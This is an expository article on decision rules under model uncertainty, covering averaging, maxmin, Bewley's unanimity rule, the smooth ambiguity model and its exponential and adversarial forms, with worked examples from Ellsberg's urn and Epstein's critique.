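# Smooth ambiguity and alpha-maxmin: decision rules between model unanimity and model averaging

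## Choosing an action when models disagree

Smooth ambiguity and alpha-maxmin are two families of rules for choosing an action when the agent does not know which probabilities are right. Ordinary decision theory tells an agent to weight the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and take the action with the highest total. This requires a probability for every outcome, but often several sets of probabilities fit the evidence about equally well. The agent can then refuse to act unless an action looks good under every set, or it can average the sets and follow the result. The two families fall between these approaches. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule that averages but penalizes an action when its value varies from one set of probabilities to another. Alpha-maxmin, which derives from a criterion of the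 economist Leonid Hurwicz, combines an action's worst case with its best case.

Disagreement of this kind is common. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, describe John, a 70-year-old smoker who looks up his ten-year risk of heart disease on five medical websites. From the same cholesterol and blood pressure readings, two of the calculators give a risk of 25 percent, one gives 27, and the other two give 50 and 53. Suppose an insurer offers John a policy that is worth its price only if his risk is above 30 percent. The average of the five estimates is 36 percent, so if John averages them he buys the policy, even though three of the five are below the break-even point. If he buys only when all five estimates favor it, he does not buy. Averaging also requires a reason to give each website a weight of one fifth. Gilboa and Marinacci make a related criticism of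 the standard theory, whose axioms require John to have a probability but do not determine which one.

### Models, values and weights

A *model* is a probability distribution over what may happen, one that the agent considers possibly correct. Each of John's calculators supplies a model. The *model set* is all the models the agent treats as plausible. The *value* of an action *under a model* is the expected utility of the action if that model is correct. For action a and model i,

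V_i(a) = Σ_s p_i(s) · u(a, s)

where s runs over the things that may happen, p_i(s) is the probability of s under model i, and u(a, s) is the utility of having taken action a when s happens.

A *model weight*, written μ_i, is the agent's probability that model i is correct. The weights add up to 1, and only some decision rules use them. The *default* is the safe action the agent takes if it chooses nothing else, such as keeping the money, leaving the file alone, or continuing the present treatment. Unless stated otherwise, the default has value 0 under every model, so a positive V_i(a) is a gain over the default and a negative one is a loss.

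*Model Uncertainty* (Marinacci, 2015) separates uncertainty within a model from uncertainty across models. Someone who knows that a die is fair still does not know how it will land, and V_i already accounts for that uncertainty. If they suspect that the die is loaded, they are also unsure which model is right. They then have a list of values for each action, V_1(a), V_2(a) and so on, and must use these values to choose an action.

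### Averaging, maxmin and unanimity

*Averaging* ranks actions by the weighted mean of their values:

Σ_i μ_i · V_i(a)

Averaging an action's expected utilities across models, with weights μ_i, is ordinary expected utility. Because expectations are linear, an agent gets the same number by first combining the models into one distribution, with probabilities Σ_i μ_i · p_i(s), and then computing expected utility once. The average doesn't show how much the models disagree. With equal weights, an action worth 1 under all ten of an agent's models has the same average as an action worth 11 under five of them and −9 under the other five.

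*Maxmin* ranks actions by their lowest value under any model in the set:

min_i V_i(a)

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave the rule its modern foundation. Their motivating thought is that an agent may have too little information to settle on one distribution, and so considers a set of them and judges each option by the smallest expected utility in that set. No weights enter. (Their theorem concerns convex sets, which contain every blend of their members. For a finite list of models this changes nothing, since a blend can never give an action a lower value than the worst model on the list does.)

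The *unanimity rule* comes from the economist Truman Bewley. It lets the agent leave the default d for action a only if

V_i(a) ≥ V_i(d) for every model i in the set

Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, express the same condition by saying that the smallest difference V_i(a) − V_i(d) across the models must be at least 0. Bewley's version requires a strict improvement under every model, which matters only when the action and the default have equal value under some model.

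Unlike averaging and maxmin, unanimity does not rank every pair of actions. If each of two actions beats the other under some model, the rule ranks neither above the other. In *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986), Bewley dropped the usual requirement that an agent be able to compare any two options. He added an assumption of inertia, under which the agent leaves the status quo only for an option it prefers.

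Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, use both unanimity and maxmin with a single set of models. Unanimity covers the choices an agent can convince others are right, while maxmin covers the choices it makes when it has to choose anyway and nobody can convince it that it is wrong. They link the two with a condition called Caution, under which the agent chooses a sure thing over an uncertain action unless every model rates the uncertain action at least as high. They concede that Caution is demanding and that many people have called worst-case evaluation unreasonable.

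Unanimity and maxmin agree on whether to leave a default worth 0, because both accept an action exactly when its lowest value across the models is at least 0. They can differ when the default's own value varies across models, and they also differ when several actions pass. Suppose action A is worth 1 under all ten models, and action B is worth 5 under nine of them and 0.5 under the tenth. Both pass the unanimity test, which doesn't choose between them. Maxmin picks A, while averaging with equal weights picks B, which has an average value of 4.55.

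### Ellsberg's three colours

The best-known reason for wanting a rule other than averaging is a pair of choices that Ellsberg put to colleagues and readers in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 balls that are either black or yellow, in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random. The first choice is between actions I and II, and the second is between III and IV. In the last column, x is the unknown probability of black, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3.

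| Action | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 | x |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 | 1 − x |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

People very often prefer I to II, and IV to III. Each preference seems natural, since I and IV are the bets with known odds, but no single probability distribution supports both. Preferring I to II means treating red as more likely than black. Preferring IV to III means treating "black or yellow" as more likely than "red or yellow", and since yellow appears in both, this means treating black as more likely than red. Changing the size of the prize does not remove the contradiction. The choices also violate what the statistician Leonard Savage called the sure-thing principle, which holds that a payoff common to both options should not affect the choice between them. The two pairs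 of bets differ only in the payoff on yellow, which is the same for both bets within each pair.

Each value of x is a model, and the last column of the table gives the value of each action if $100 has utility 1 and $0 has utility 0. Averaging over models does not produce the common pattern. If the weights treat black and yellow alike, the average of x is 1/3, so II is as good as I and III is as good as IV. If the average is below 1/3, the averager chooses I and III, and if it is above 1/3, II and IV. Maxmin does produce the pattern. It favors I over II because the worst value of II is 0 and I has a certain value of 1/3, and it favors IV over III because the worst value of III is 1/3 and IV has a certain value of 2/3. The minimum has to be over models, because a rule based only on the lowest possible payoff would rank all four actions equally, since each can pay nothing.

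Ellsberg called the difference between the two kinds of bet *ambiguity*. The chance of red is a *risk* because its probability is known, while the chance of black is ambiguous because the agent is uncertain which probability is right. Ellsberg thought ambiguity depended on the quality of a person's information, including how well the pieces agree, and could be high even when information was plentiful, if the evidence or the experts conflicted, as John's five calculators do.

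An ambiguity-averse person may prefer tossing a coin to choose between two bets over taking either bet directly. If the person tosses a fair coin and bets on black for heads and yellow for tails, the chance of winning is half of x plus half of (2/3 − x), where x is the share of black balls. This equals 1/3 whatever the value of x. Maxmin values a bet on black or yellow alone at 0, but the coin-toss mixture at 1/3. The symmetric averager values all three at 1/3 and so is indifferent among them. Gilboa and Schmeidler include this preference for hedging in their axioms as uncertainty aversion, which requires that a mixture of two equally good options never be worse than either of them.

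Ellsberg's evidence about behaviour is informal. He collected answers from people he knew or lectured to, not from a controlled sample, though he cites a nearly identical experiment by John Chipman that supported the same finding for a version with two urns. The economists Gerard Debreu and Paul Samuelson were among those who stuck to Savage's axioms. Many others violated them and kept to their choices after Ellsberg had shown them the conflict, including Savage himself the last time Ellsberg tried him. Carelessness alone therefore doesn't explain the pattern. Whether violating the axioms is good policy depends a lot on what the agent stands to lose by ignoring the disagreement between models.

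### Nine models against one

Suppose an agent has ten models, each with weight 1/10. An action is worth 1 under nine of the models and −L under the tenth, while the default is worth 0.

Averaging gives the action the value

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × L

which is at least 0 as long as L is no more than 9. At L = 8.9 the average is 0.01, and the agent goes ahead with something that is almost nine times as harmful under the dissenting model as it is useful under any of the others. Unanimity and maxmin reject the action for every L above 0. At L = 0.01 the average is 0.899, close to the most it could be, and the agent still stays with the default.

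Unanimity therefore gives each model a *strict veto*, the power to block an action whatever the other models imply. This is attractive because it provides a guarantee. If the true model is in the set, any accepted action has a value of at least 0 under it, since the action has a value of at least 0 under every model in the set. The agent doesn't need to know which model is true or have good weights, and the guarantee holds whether the agent would have given the true model a weight of one half or one in a million. An averager in the ten-model case lacks this protection. If the tenth model is true, the averager has accepted an action with an expected loss of up to 9.

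The guarantee concerns expected utility under the true model, so an accepted action can still turn out badly by chance. It also fails if the true model is missing from the set. This gives the agent a reason to use a larger set, but under the veto, adding a model can never make another action acceptable and may well rule some out.

Under unanimity, one eccentric model is enough to block an action. If the gain under the nine models rose from 1 to a million and L stayed at 0.01, unanimity would still reject the action. It would do so even if the tenth model were a crank theory with a weight of one in a billion, because the rule doesn't use weights. Large sets make this worse even without crank theories. If each model had an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly showing a loss for a good action, a set of ten models would approve the action about 60 percent of the time, and a set of a hundred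 about 0.6 percent of the time. Real models share data and assumptions, so their mistakes tend to occur together and the drop would be less severe, but larger sets would still reject good actions more often.

One response is to restrict the set of models. Bewley (2011), in *Knightian decision theory and econometric inferences*, does this for linear regression by tying the set of distributions to a standardised degree of uncertainty aversion. This gives the agent a principled way to draw the boundary, but a single model just inside it is still enough to block an action, while one just outside has no effect. Gilboa and Marinacci think that keeping the status quo until an alternative is better under every model may be a fair description of how organisations behave, but they add that many people consider it less than rational.

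The strict veto is still used in designs for AI agents. *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) places a gate between an agent and the outside world. The gate releases an action only if it is safe in every plausible state the agent has not ruled out. In the paper's simulator, a version that could not gather more evidence held back in 52.8 percent of episodes.

Most people would probably want a less absolute rule that accepts the action at L = 0.01 and rejects it well before L reaches 9. Under any such rule, a loss under a single model no longer always rules out an action, so the one-line guarantee no longer holds. How large a loss can an accepted action then have under one model in the set, possibly the true one?

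## The smooth ambiguity rule: weighting models and penalising disagreement

The smooth ambiguity rule uses the same values and weights as averaging, but a gain under one model no longer fully makes up for an equal loss under another. Klibanoff and colleagues rank actions by

Σ_i μ_i · φ(V_i(a))

where φ is an increasing function. To apply the rule, the agent computes the action's value under each model, puts each value through φ, and averages the results using the model weights. If φ is concave, its slope falls as values rise, so a value one unit below the average lowers the score by more than a value one unit above it raises the score. An action whose value varies across models therefore scores lower than a steadier action with the same average.

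The score is in units of φ, which mean little by themselves. Undoing φ at the end turns the score back into utility:

C(a) = φ⁻¹( Σ_i μ_i · φ(V_i(a)) )

This *smooth value* is the sure utility that the agent considers exactly as good as the action. It ranks actions in the same order as the score. With the exponential function φ(x) = −exp(−λx), it becomes

C(a) = −(1/λ) · ln Σ_i μ_i · exp(−λ · V_i(a))

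The *caution parameter* λ is a positive number, and a larger λ means a heavier penalty for disagreement.

### A bet worth 0.25 or 0.75

Suppose a bet yields 1 unit of utility if some event happens and nothing otherwise. The agent has two equally weighted models. The event has probability 1/4 under one and 3/4 under the other, so the bet's expected utility is 0.25 under the first and 0.75 under the second, with an average of 0.50.

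With λ = 4, φ turns 0.25 into −exp(−1), or about −0.368, and 0.75 into −exp(−3), or about −0.050. The mean of these is −0.209, and undoing φ gives −(1/4) · ln 0.209, which is about 0.39. Other values of λ give:

| Rule | Value of the bet |
|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.50 |
| Smooth, λ = 1 | 0.47 |
| Smooth, λ = 4 | 0.39 |
| Smooth, λ = 20 | 0.28 |
| Smooth, λ = 100 | 0.26 |
| Maxmin | 0.25 |

A bet on a fair coin is worth 0.50 under both models, so its smooth value is 0.50 for any λ. The rule penalizes disagreement between models, while the utility function accounts for the risk within each model. At λ = 4, the agent would give up about 0.11 units of utility to exchange the ambiguous bet for the coin bet.

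The effect of λ depends on the scale of the utilities, because doubling every utility changes the ranking in the same way as doubling λ. For example, the action worth 11 under five models and −9 under five others has an average value of 1. At λ = 0.01, its smooth value is 0.50, so the agent would still take it over a default worth 0. At λ = 0.1, its smooth value is −3.34 and the agent keeps the default, although the same λ would produce almost no caution for the small bet above.

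The rule also produces the common choices in Ellsberg's urn. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to two models, one with no black balls and one with no yellow balls. At λ = 4, the bet on black has a smooth value of 0.16, against 0.33 for the bet on red. The bet on red or yellow has a smooth value of 0.49, against 0.67 for the bet on black or yellow, so the agent picks the bet with known odds both times.

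### Three axioms and two utility functions

Klibanoff and colleagues derive the rule from three assumptions about an agent's preferences. One is that the agent maximizes expected utility when choosing among lotteries with known odds. These choices reveal an ordinary utility function u, which describes the agent's attitude to risk.

Another assumption is that the agent also maximizes expected utility when choosing among *second-order acts*, which are bets on which model is correct. The utility function for these bets, v, may be different. Choices among them reveal both v and the model weights μ.

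The remaining axiom connects the two kinds of choice. Under any one model, an action is a lottery with known odds, and the agent finds some sure amount of money as good as that lottery. The axiom requires the agent to rank the action as it would rank a ticket that pays the sure amount for whichever model is correct.

An example in dollars shows how φ comes out of these assumptions. Let the bet pay $100, and let u(x) be the square root of x/100, so that $100 has utility 1. Under the model with probability 1/4, the bet has an expected utility of 0.25 and is as good as a sure $6.25. Under the other model it has an expected utility of 0.75 and is as good as a sure $56.25. By the connecting axiom, the agent treats the bet as a ticket paying $6.25 if the first model is right and $56.25 if the second is. It evaluates the ticket with v and the model weights:

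½ · v($6.25) + ½ · v($56.25)

In general, the sure amount under model i is u⁻¹(V_i), so the ticket's utility if model i is right is v(u⁻¹(V_i)). The function φ = v∘u⁻¹ first undoes u and then applies v. If v and u are the same function, φ leaves every value unchanged, the agent averages across the models, and the bet is worth $25. If v is more concave than u, φ is concave and the bet is worth less. With exponential φ, it is worth $15.33 at λ = 4 and $8.10 at λ = 20.

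A concave φ therefore means that the agent dislikes uncertainty about which model is right more than the uncertainty in a lottery. Klibanoff and colleagues suggest that a person might reasonably be more careful when relying on a guess than on known odds. For example, a guess that one of several experts has a 20 percent chance of being the best informed rests on much less than knowing that a lottery ticket wins 20 percent of the time.

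They call an agent ambiguity averse if it always likes a sure utility equal to an action's average value at least as much as the action itself. They prove that this holds exactly when φ is concave. The proof also assumes that u and v stay the same when the agent's information changes. Otherwise, φ could change with the evidence and would not represent a fixed attitude.

### Separating beliefs from attitude

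Under the smooth rule, the weights μ describe what the agent believes about the models and φ describes how much it dislikes their disagreement. An analyst can change one and hold the other fixed. Klibanoff and colleagues call one agent more ambiguity averse than another when the two share the same u and μ and the less averse agent accepts every action that the more averse one prefers to a sure amount. For smooth φ, this holds exactly when the ratio

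−φ″(x) / φ′(x)

is at least as large for the more averse agent at every x. For the exponential function the ratio equals λ everywhere.

Maxmin represents both information and caution through the model set, so if one agent has a larger set than another, it may have poorer information or be more cautious with the same information. If the set must contain only what the evidence leaves open, every maxmin agent has the same extreme attitude to ambiguity. Klibanoff and colleagues give the example of an employer and a worker with the same information about an uncertain output. An economist might ask how the best contract changes if the worker becomes more ambiguity averse. Under maxmin, this would mean enlarging the worker's set while keeping the information the same, and Klibanoff and colleagues know of no result that shows how to do this.

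They illustrate the separation with an investor who has one dollar to divide between two assets. The safe asset returns $1.15 per dollar. The ambiguous asset returns $2 if an event happens and $1 if it does not, and the investor gives equal weight to probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4. With risk aversion fixed, the best share for the safe asset rises from 13 percent at λ = 0 to 34 percent at λ = 20 and 68 percent at λ = 200. (These values of λ are milder than they look, because the utilities of $1 and $2 in the example differ by only about 0.12.)

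Here, higher risk aversion could explain the same holdings without any role for ambiguity, but this is not true in general. Suppose the alternative to the ambiguous asset is a risky one that returns $3 or $1 with known, equal probabilities. At λ = 0 the investor puts 48 percent into the risky asset. Raising λ to 200 increases that share to 64 percent, whereas raising the risk-aversion coefficient from 2 to 200 reduces it to 33 percent.

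The derivation is weakened by its use of bets on which model is right, because it is hard to see how anyone would settle a bet on whether the true probability is 1/4 or 3/4. Klibanoff and colleagues answer that an observable event, such as the discovery that one expert was the best informed, can stand in for the model. This helps only where such an event exists. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, avoid the difficulty by starting from preferences over actions that yield a lottery with known odds in each state of the world. In particular, they study an agent who believes data could eventually reveal the true model.

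Testing the smooth rule requires inferring both φ and the weights from an agent's choices. The experimental paper *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) leaves the rule out of its nonparametric tests because it is difficult to test without assuming particular functional forms. The axioms also assume that the agent has meaningful weights.

### From averaging to maxmin

If φ is a straight line, the smooth rule is averaging. With φ(x) = bx + c and b positive, the score is b times the average value plus c, which ranks actions as the average does. The exponential rule approaches averaging as λ goes to 0. For small λ,

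C(a) ≈ Σ_i μ_i · V_i(a) − (λ/2) · (variance of V_i(a) across the models)

For the bet worth 0.25 or 0.75, the variance is 0.0625, so at λ = 1 the approximation gives 0.469, which matches the exact value to three decimal places.

Because the penalty depends on the variance, small disagreements lower an action's value very little. If the two models valued the bet at 0.49 and 0.51, the smooth rule with λ = 4 would subtract about 0.0002, while maxmin would subtract 0.01, fifty times as much. The rule is smooth in this sense. Under maxmin, a slight change in an action can switch which model is worst, which puts kinks in the agent's indifference curves.

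As λ grows without limit, the exponential rule becomes maxmin. Let m be the action's lowest value under any model with positive weight, and let w be the weight of a model that gives this value. The sum inside the logarithm is at least w · exp(−λm), because it contains that term, and at most exp(−λm), because no value is lower than m. Taking logarithms and dividing by −λ gives

m ≤ C(a) ≤ m + (1/λ) · ln(1/w)

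The last term shrinks to 0 as λ grows, so C(a) approaches m. Models with zero weight are not in the sum, so the limit is maxmin over the models the agent gives positive weight. Klibanoff and colleagues prove a version of this result that does not require φ to be exponential, where the ratio −φ″/φ′ goes to infinity at every value.

The sizes of the positive weights affect the smooth value at every finite λ, though not in the limit. Suppose the pessimistic model in the bet has a weight of one in a million instead of one half. The smooth value is then 0.75 at λ = 20, about what it would be without that model. It falls to 0.39 at λ = 100 and to 0.26 at λ = 1,000. A crank theory with a tiny weight, which could block any action under the strict veto, therefore has little effect under the smooth rule unless λ or the loss it predicts is very large. The inequality above also limits how bad an accepted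 action can be under a single model.

Higher stakes have the same effect as higher λ. If the bet pays ten times as much, its values are 2.5 and 7.5, and its smooth value at λ = 4 is 2.67. This is ten times what the original bet would be worth at λ = 40. An agent with a fixed λ is therefore close to averaging when stakes are small and close to maxmin when they are large. Schmidt (2019), in *Elicitation of ambiguous beliefs with mixing bets*, uses this to find out which probabilities a person takes seriously. At various odds, each person can bet on an event, bet against it, or hedge by splitting the stake. Schmidt proves that if −φ″/φ′ stays above some positive number, then as the prize grows, the range of odds at which the person hedges widens towards the full range of probabilities with positive weight.

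For some other choices of φ, the smooth rule stays close to averaging at any stakes. Chambers and Echenique (2026), in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, take φ(z) = z − exp(−z) and consider only actions that never pay less than 0. The score is then the average value minus the weighted mean of exp(−V_i). Since V_i is never negative, exp(−V_i) lies between 0 and 1, so the score is at most 1 below the average. An agent using this rule therefore gives up at most 1 unit of average value compared with an averager. This bound is uninformative for the bet worth 0.25 or 0.75, but for actions worth thousands it means that the two rules nearly agree.

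Maxmin has no such guarantee, because its distance from averaging grows in proportion to the stakes. The distance is 0.25 for the original bet and 25 for a bet a hundred times as large. Chambers and Echenique do not cover the plain exponential rule, which fails in the same way. At λ = 4, the larger bet has a smooth value of 25.17 and an average of 50.

The difference comes from how φ behaves at high values. For z − exp(−z) the ratio −φ″/φ′ is 1/(1 + exp(z)), which falls towards 0 as values rise, so the agent almost stops caring about disagreement when every model predicts a high value. Chambers and Echenique argue that behavior at large stakes determines whether averaging is a good approximation, but they do not claim that people behave like this agent. The guarantee also requires values to be nonnegative. A value of −9 under some model would contribute a score of about −8,100 before weighting,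 so an agent comparing risky actions with a default worth 0 can end up very far from averaging.

### An adversary who pays to shift the weights

The exponential rule has a second interpretation, in which the agent does use a weighted average but somebody has tampered with the weights. Imagine an adversary who replaces μ with new weights q in order to make the action look as bad as possible. The adversary has to pay for the change, and the price depends on the *relative entropy* of q with respect to μ, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

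KL(q‖μ) = Σ_i q_i · ln(q_i / μ_i)

This is 0 when q equals μ and positive otherwise. The adversary pays 1/λ per unit, and the payment is added to the action's value. The smooth value is what remains after the adversary has done its worst:

−(1/λ) · ln Σ_i μ_i · exp(−λ · V_i) = min over q of [ Σ_i q_i · V_i + (1/λ) · KL(q‖μ) ]

Mathematicians call this the Donsker–Varadhan identity. Hashidate (2026), in *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility*, gives a short proof, which goes as follows for a list of models. Let Z be the sum Σ_i μ_i · exp(−λV_i), so that the smooth value is C = −(1/λ) · ln Z. Define the weights

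q*_i = μ_i · exp(−λV_i) / Z

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives V_i = C − (1/λ) · ln(q*_i / μ_i). Substituting this for V_i in the adversary's problem makes the μ_i cancel, and for any weights q the result is

Σ_i q_i · V_i + (1/λ) · KL(q‖μ) = C + (1/λ) · KL(q‖q*)

Relative entropy is never negative and is 0 only when its two arguments are equal. The right-hand side is therefore smallest when q = q*, where it equals C.

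The adversary obtains the weights q* by multiplying each model's weight by exp(−λV_i), which favors models under which the action does badly, and then rescaling so that the weights add up to 1. For the bet at λ = 4, the pessimistic model's weight rises from 0.50 to 0.88. The average under the new weights is 0.31, and adding the adversary's penalty of 0.08 gives the 0.39 found earlier. At λ = 20, the pessimistic model gets more than 99.99 percent of the weight and the penalty is about 0.03.

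When λ is close to 0, the penalty for shifting weight is so large that the adversary leaves μ almost unchanged, and the agent averages the models. When λ is very large, the penalty is close to zero, and the adversary moves almost all the weight to the worst model. At any λ, the adversary can't shift weight to a model that has zero weight under μ, because the relative entropy would be infinite.

The adversary chooses new weights for each action. For the opposite bet, which pays if the event does not happen, the extra weight goes to the other model. At λ = 4, each bet has a smooth value of 0.39, although exactly one of them will pay 1. Fixed weights could not give both values, because the two would then add up to 1. Unlike a smooth agent, an agent that used one pessimistic distribution for all its decisions would therefore not show Ellsberg's pattern.

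The new weight q*_i is also the rate at which the action's smooth value rises with its value under model i. At λ = 4, an improvement of 0.01 under the pessimistic model adds about 0.009 to the bet's smooth value, and the same improvement under the optimistic model adds about 0.001. An averager would count each improvement as 0.005, and a maxmin agent would ignore the one under the optimistic model.

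### What singles out the exponential form

The three axioms don't require φ to be exponential. The most direct argument for that form assumes that adding the same utility to every outcome of two actions never changes which one an agent prefers. Klibanoff and colleagues call this a *constant ambiguity attitude* and prove that it implies φ is either linear or exponential.

One of their examples shows how another φ can fail this test. Let φ be the natural logarithm, and compare an action worth 0.18 under both of two equally weighted models with an action worth 0.1 under one and 0.3 under the other. The agent prefers the first action. If both actions gain 50 units of utility under both models, the agent prefers the second, because the logarithm is almost straight between 50.1 and 50.3. With exponential φ, the same gain adds exactly 50 to both smooth values, so their ranking doesn't change. The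 choice therefore doesn't depend on where the utility scale has its zero, which is convenient when an agent compares actions with a default. Some people may want caution to fade as prospects improve, though, and for them the logarithm's behavior is reasonable.

Tomasz Strzalecki's *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (2011) takes another route. It starts from *variational preferences*, under which the agent evaluates each action as if an adversary chose the probability distribution that minimises expected utility plus a penalty specific to that distribution. Strzalecki shows that an agent with such preferences can also rank actions by an average of φ-transformed utilities only when the penalty is proportional to relative entropy. If each model is treated as a state of the world, the smooth rule and the penalised adversary therefore describe the same agent only when φ is exponential,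 with averaging as the limit.

Hashidate's uniqueness theorem, from November 2026, concerns an agent that has a further worry. It doubts its model weights, and it also suspects that each model is slightly wrong. Within model i it therefore replaces the expected utility V_i with a more cautious value

v_i = −(1/κ) · ln Σ_s p_i(s) · exp(−κ · u(a, s))

where κ is a second caution parameter. By the identity above, this is the value left after an adversary has paid to change the probabilities inside the model. The agent then combines the v_i with φ and the weights μ.

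If φ is exponential and λ equals κ, the two layers collapse into one. The outer formula needs exp(−λv_i), and this is exactly the sum inside the logarithm that defines v_i. The logarithms cancel, and what remains is

−(1/λ) · ln Σ_s p̄(s) · exp(−λ · u(a, s))

where p̄ is the average of the models' probabilities, using the weights μ. Hashidate proves that no other continuous, increasing φ does this for every set of models, every set of weights and every action, apart from rescalings of the same exponential. The main idea is short. Let y_i = −exp(−κv_i) and treat φ as a function of y instead of v. The collapse requires this function to turn every weighted average of the y_i into the same weighted average of its own values, and only a straight line does that.

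This argument for using the exponential in the smooth rule is weaker than it may seem. Once the layers collapse, the value of a bet depends only on the averaged distribution p̄, and disagreement between the models has no separate effect. With λ = κ = 4, the bet worth 0.25 or 0.75 has the same value as a bet on a fair coin, 0.17, so the agent would not show Ellsberg's pattern. The ordinary smooth rule has no caution inside the models, which corresponds to κ = 0, so its two parameters never match. Constant ambiguity attitude is a better reason to choose the exponential for an agent that wants to respond to disagreement.

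When λ and κ differ, Hashidate shows that for small stakes the agent's overall caution is approximately

(1 − R) · κ + R · λ

where R is the share of the variance in an action's payoff that comes from disagreement between models. This share can be small even when the models differ a lot. In Hashidate's example, one forecast gives a 50 percent chance of an economic boom and the other 20 percent, with equal weights. Disagreement accounts for only about 10 percent of the variance of a claim that pays in a boom, because most of the uncertainty remains whichever forecast is right.

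Hashidate also examines the penalty imposed on the adversary. Relative entropy is one of a family of measures of the distance between distributions, called power divergences, and the only one that leads to the exponential formula. With another, the chi-squared divergence, the agent subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average, provided λ is small enough relative to the spread of values. The variance does not distinguish one very bad model from one very good one. For example, an action worth 1 under nine of ten equally weighted models and −9 under the tenth has an average of 0 and a variance of 9, as does its mirror image, worth −1 under nine and 9 under the tenth. With a penalty of 5 per unit of divergence, the chi-squared adversary lowers the value of both to −0.45. With the same penalty, which corresponds to λ = 0.2, the exponential rule gives −1.47 to the action with the one very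 bad model and −0.55 to its mirror image.

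## Should an agent that has model weights simply average?

An agent with model weights can combine its models into one distribution, which gives it a probability for every event. Decision theorists call this *reduction*, because it turns a lottery over lotteries into a single lottery. The bet worth 0.25 or 0.75, for example, pays with an overall probability of 1/2. The averager argues that a 1/2 chance is worth the same however the agent arrived at it, but under the smooth rule, this bet is worth less than a bet on a fair coin.

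The argument for averaging is persuasive because of the sure-thing principle, under which a payoff that two bets share should not affect the choice between them. The smooth agent violates this principle in Ellsberg's urn. It prefers a bet on red to a bet on black when yellow pays nothing, but prefers black to red when yellow pays $100 in both bets, although its own weights make red and black equally likely.

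A smooth agent can miss a sure gain by judging bets one at a time. Suppose someone offers it the bet worth 0.25 or 0.75 at a price of 0.45, and then offers the opposite bet at the same price. At λ = 4, the agent values each bet at 0.39 and declines both, though together they cost 0.90 and always pay 1. If it knows that both offers are coming, it values the pair at 1 and buys both. An averager can safely judge these bets one at a time.

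Gilboa and Marinacci give a version of the averager's argument for an urn of 100 black and white balls in unknown proportions. The information about the two colors is symmetric, so the weights should be too, and each color then has a 50 percent chance. They consider the example misleading because its symmetry makes one set of probabilities so tempting. Without such symmetry, an agent may have to pick its probabilities arbitrarily, and they doubt that it is rational to base important decisions on them. This is a good objection to averaging, but it also applies to the smooth rule, which needs the same weights.

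### A guessed 20 percent and a known 20 percent

Defenders of the smooth rule reply that a guessed 20 percent deserves more caution than a known 20 percent. We can test this claim with two kinds of lottery ticket. The known ticket wins with probability 20 percent, while the guessed ticket wins with probability 10 percent under one model and 30 percent under another, with the two models weighted equally.

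The difference matters to someone who buys a hundred tickets with separate draws. A hundred known tickets produce about 20 wins, with a standard deviation of 4, whereas a hundred guessed tickets produce either about 10 wins or about 30, with a standard deviation of almost 11. Ordinary risk aversion about the total is therefore a reason to prefer the known tickets, even without φ.

The seller may also know more than the buyer. *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2009) explains Ellsberg's pattern as a habit carried over from daily life. Avoiding unknown odds is useful when other people can manipulate them, as they often can, and people keep doing it in experiments where nobody can. An averager who suspects the seller can assign a lower probability to winning.

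The remaining case is a single ticket, with no opponent and nothing to learn for later. By the agent's own weights both tickets win 20 percent of the time, so the only reason left for caution is that the weights may be wrong. Denti and Pomatto point out that this leads to a regress, since an agent that puts weights on probabilities because it doubts them seems to have the same reason to doubt the weights. The exponential rule makes some allowance for this doubt. In its adversary form, the agent values an action as if someone could shift the weights but faced a penalty for doing so, and λ expresses how much the agent distrusts the weights. The reduction argument takes the weights as given, so it cannot show that this distrust is a mistake, but nothing about the guessed ticket forces an agent to distrust its weights either. An agent that uses a positive λ for a single choice is choosing to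 protect itself against bad weights.

### Betting on how an urn was filled

Epstein (2010), in *A Paradox for the “Smooth Ambiguity” Model of Preference*, argues that the smooth rule is cautious in the wrong places. One thought experiment uses two urns. The color urn holds one red ball and two others, each of which is blue or green. Its contents depend on a draw from a construction urn, which holds one ball labeled r and two labeled b or g in unknown numbers:

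- Label r puts one ball of each color in the color urn.
- Label b puts in one red ball and two blue ones.
- Label g puts in one red ball and two green ones.

A person can bet on the color or on the label. Red and r each have a known chance of 1/3, so someone who dislikes ambiguity would presumably prefer red to blue and r to b. If anything, the preference should be stronger for labels, because the person knows nothing about the split between b and g but knows that blue has a chance of at least 1/9. The label r comes up a third of the time, and when it does, a third of the balls are blue.

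Epstein applies the smooth rule with the three possible contents of the color urn as the models. With equal weights and λ = 4, the bet on red is worth 0.33 and the bet on blue 0.20, as expected. But a bet on the label is a bet on which model is correct, and the rule's axioms require the agent to evaluate such bets by expected utility. The agent is therefore indifferent between r and b, so it shows Ellsberg's pattern only for the urn it knows more about.

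A variation tests the claim that the weights describe beliefs while φ describes attitude. The construction urn holds 90 balls, 30 of them labeled r, and the person then learns that there are at least 20 each of b and g. A bet on blue should become more attractive, because its odds are less uncertain. But by symmetry, the three models each have a weight of 1/3 both before and after the news. Only a change in φ could raise the value of the bet, which would mean φ isn't a fixed trait of the person. Epstein concludes that economists aren't justified in measuring ambiguity aversion with urns and then using the result in models of the stock market.

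Epstein's last step is to tell the agent that its weights are the true odds. The agent now knows every probability, but neither its weights nor φ has changed, so it still prefers red to blue. On this account, ambiguity aversion is a failure to combine known probabilities correctly.

The evidence is mixed on whether people who dislike ambiguity also make this error. Evren (2017), in *Cautious and Globally Ambiguity Averse*, cites an experiment by Yoram Halevy in which the behavior of 40 percent of subjects matched a theory linking the two. A later experiment found a significant correlation, and another found only a weak association.

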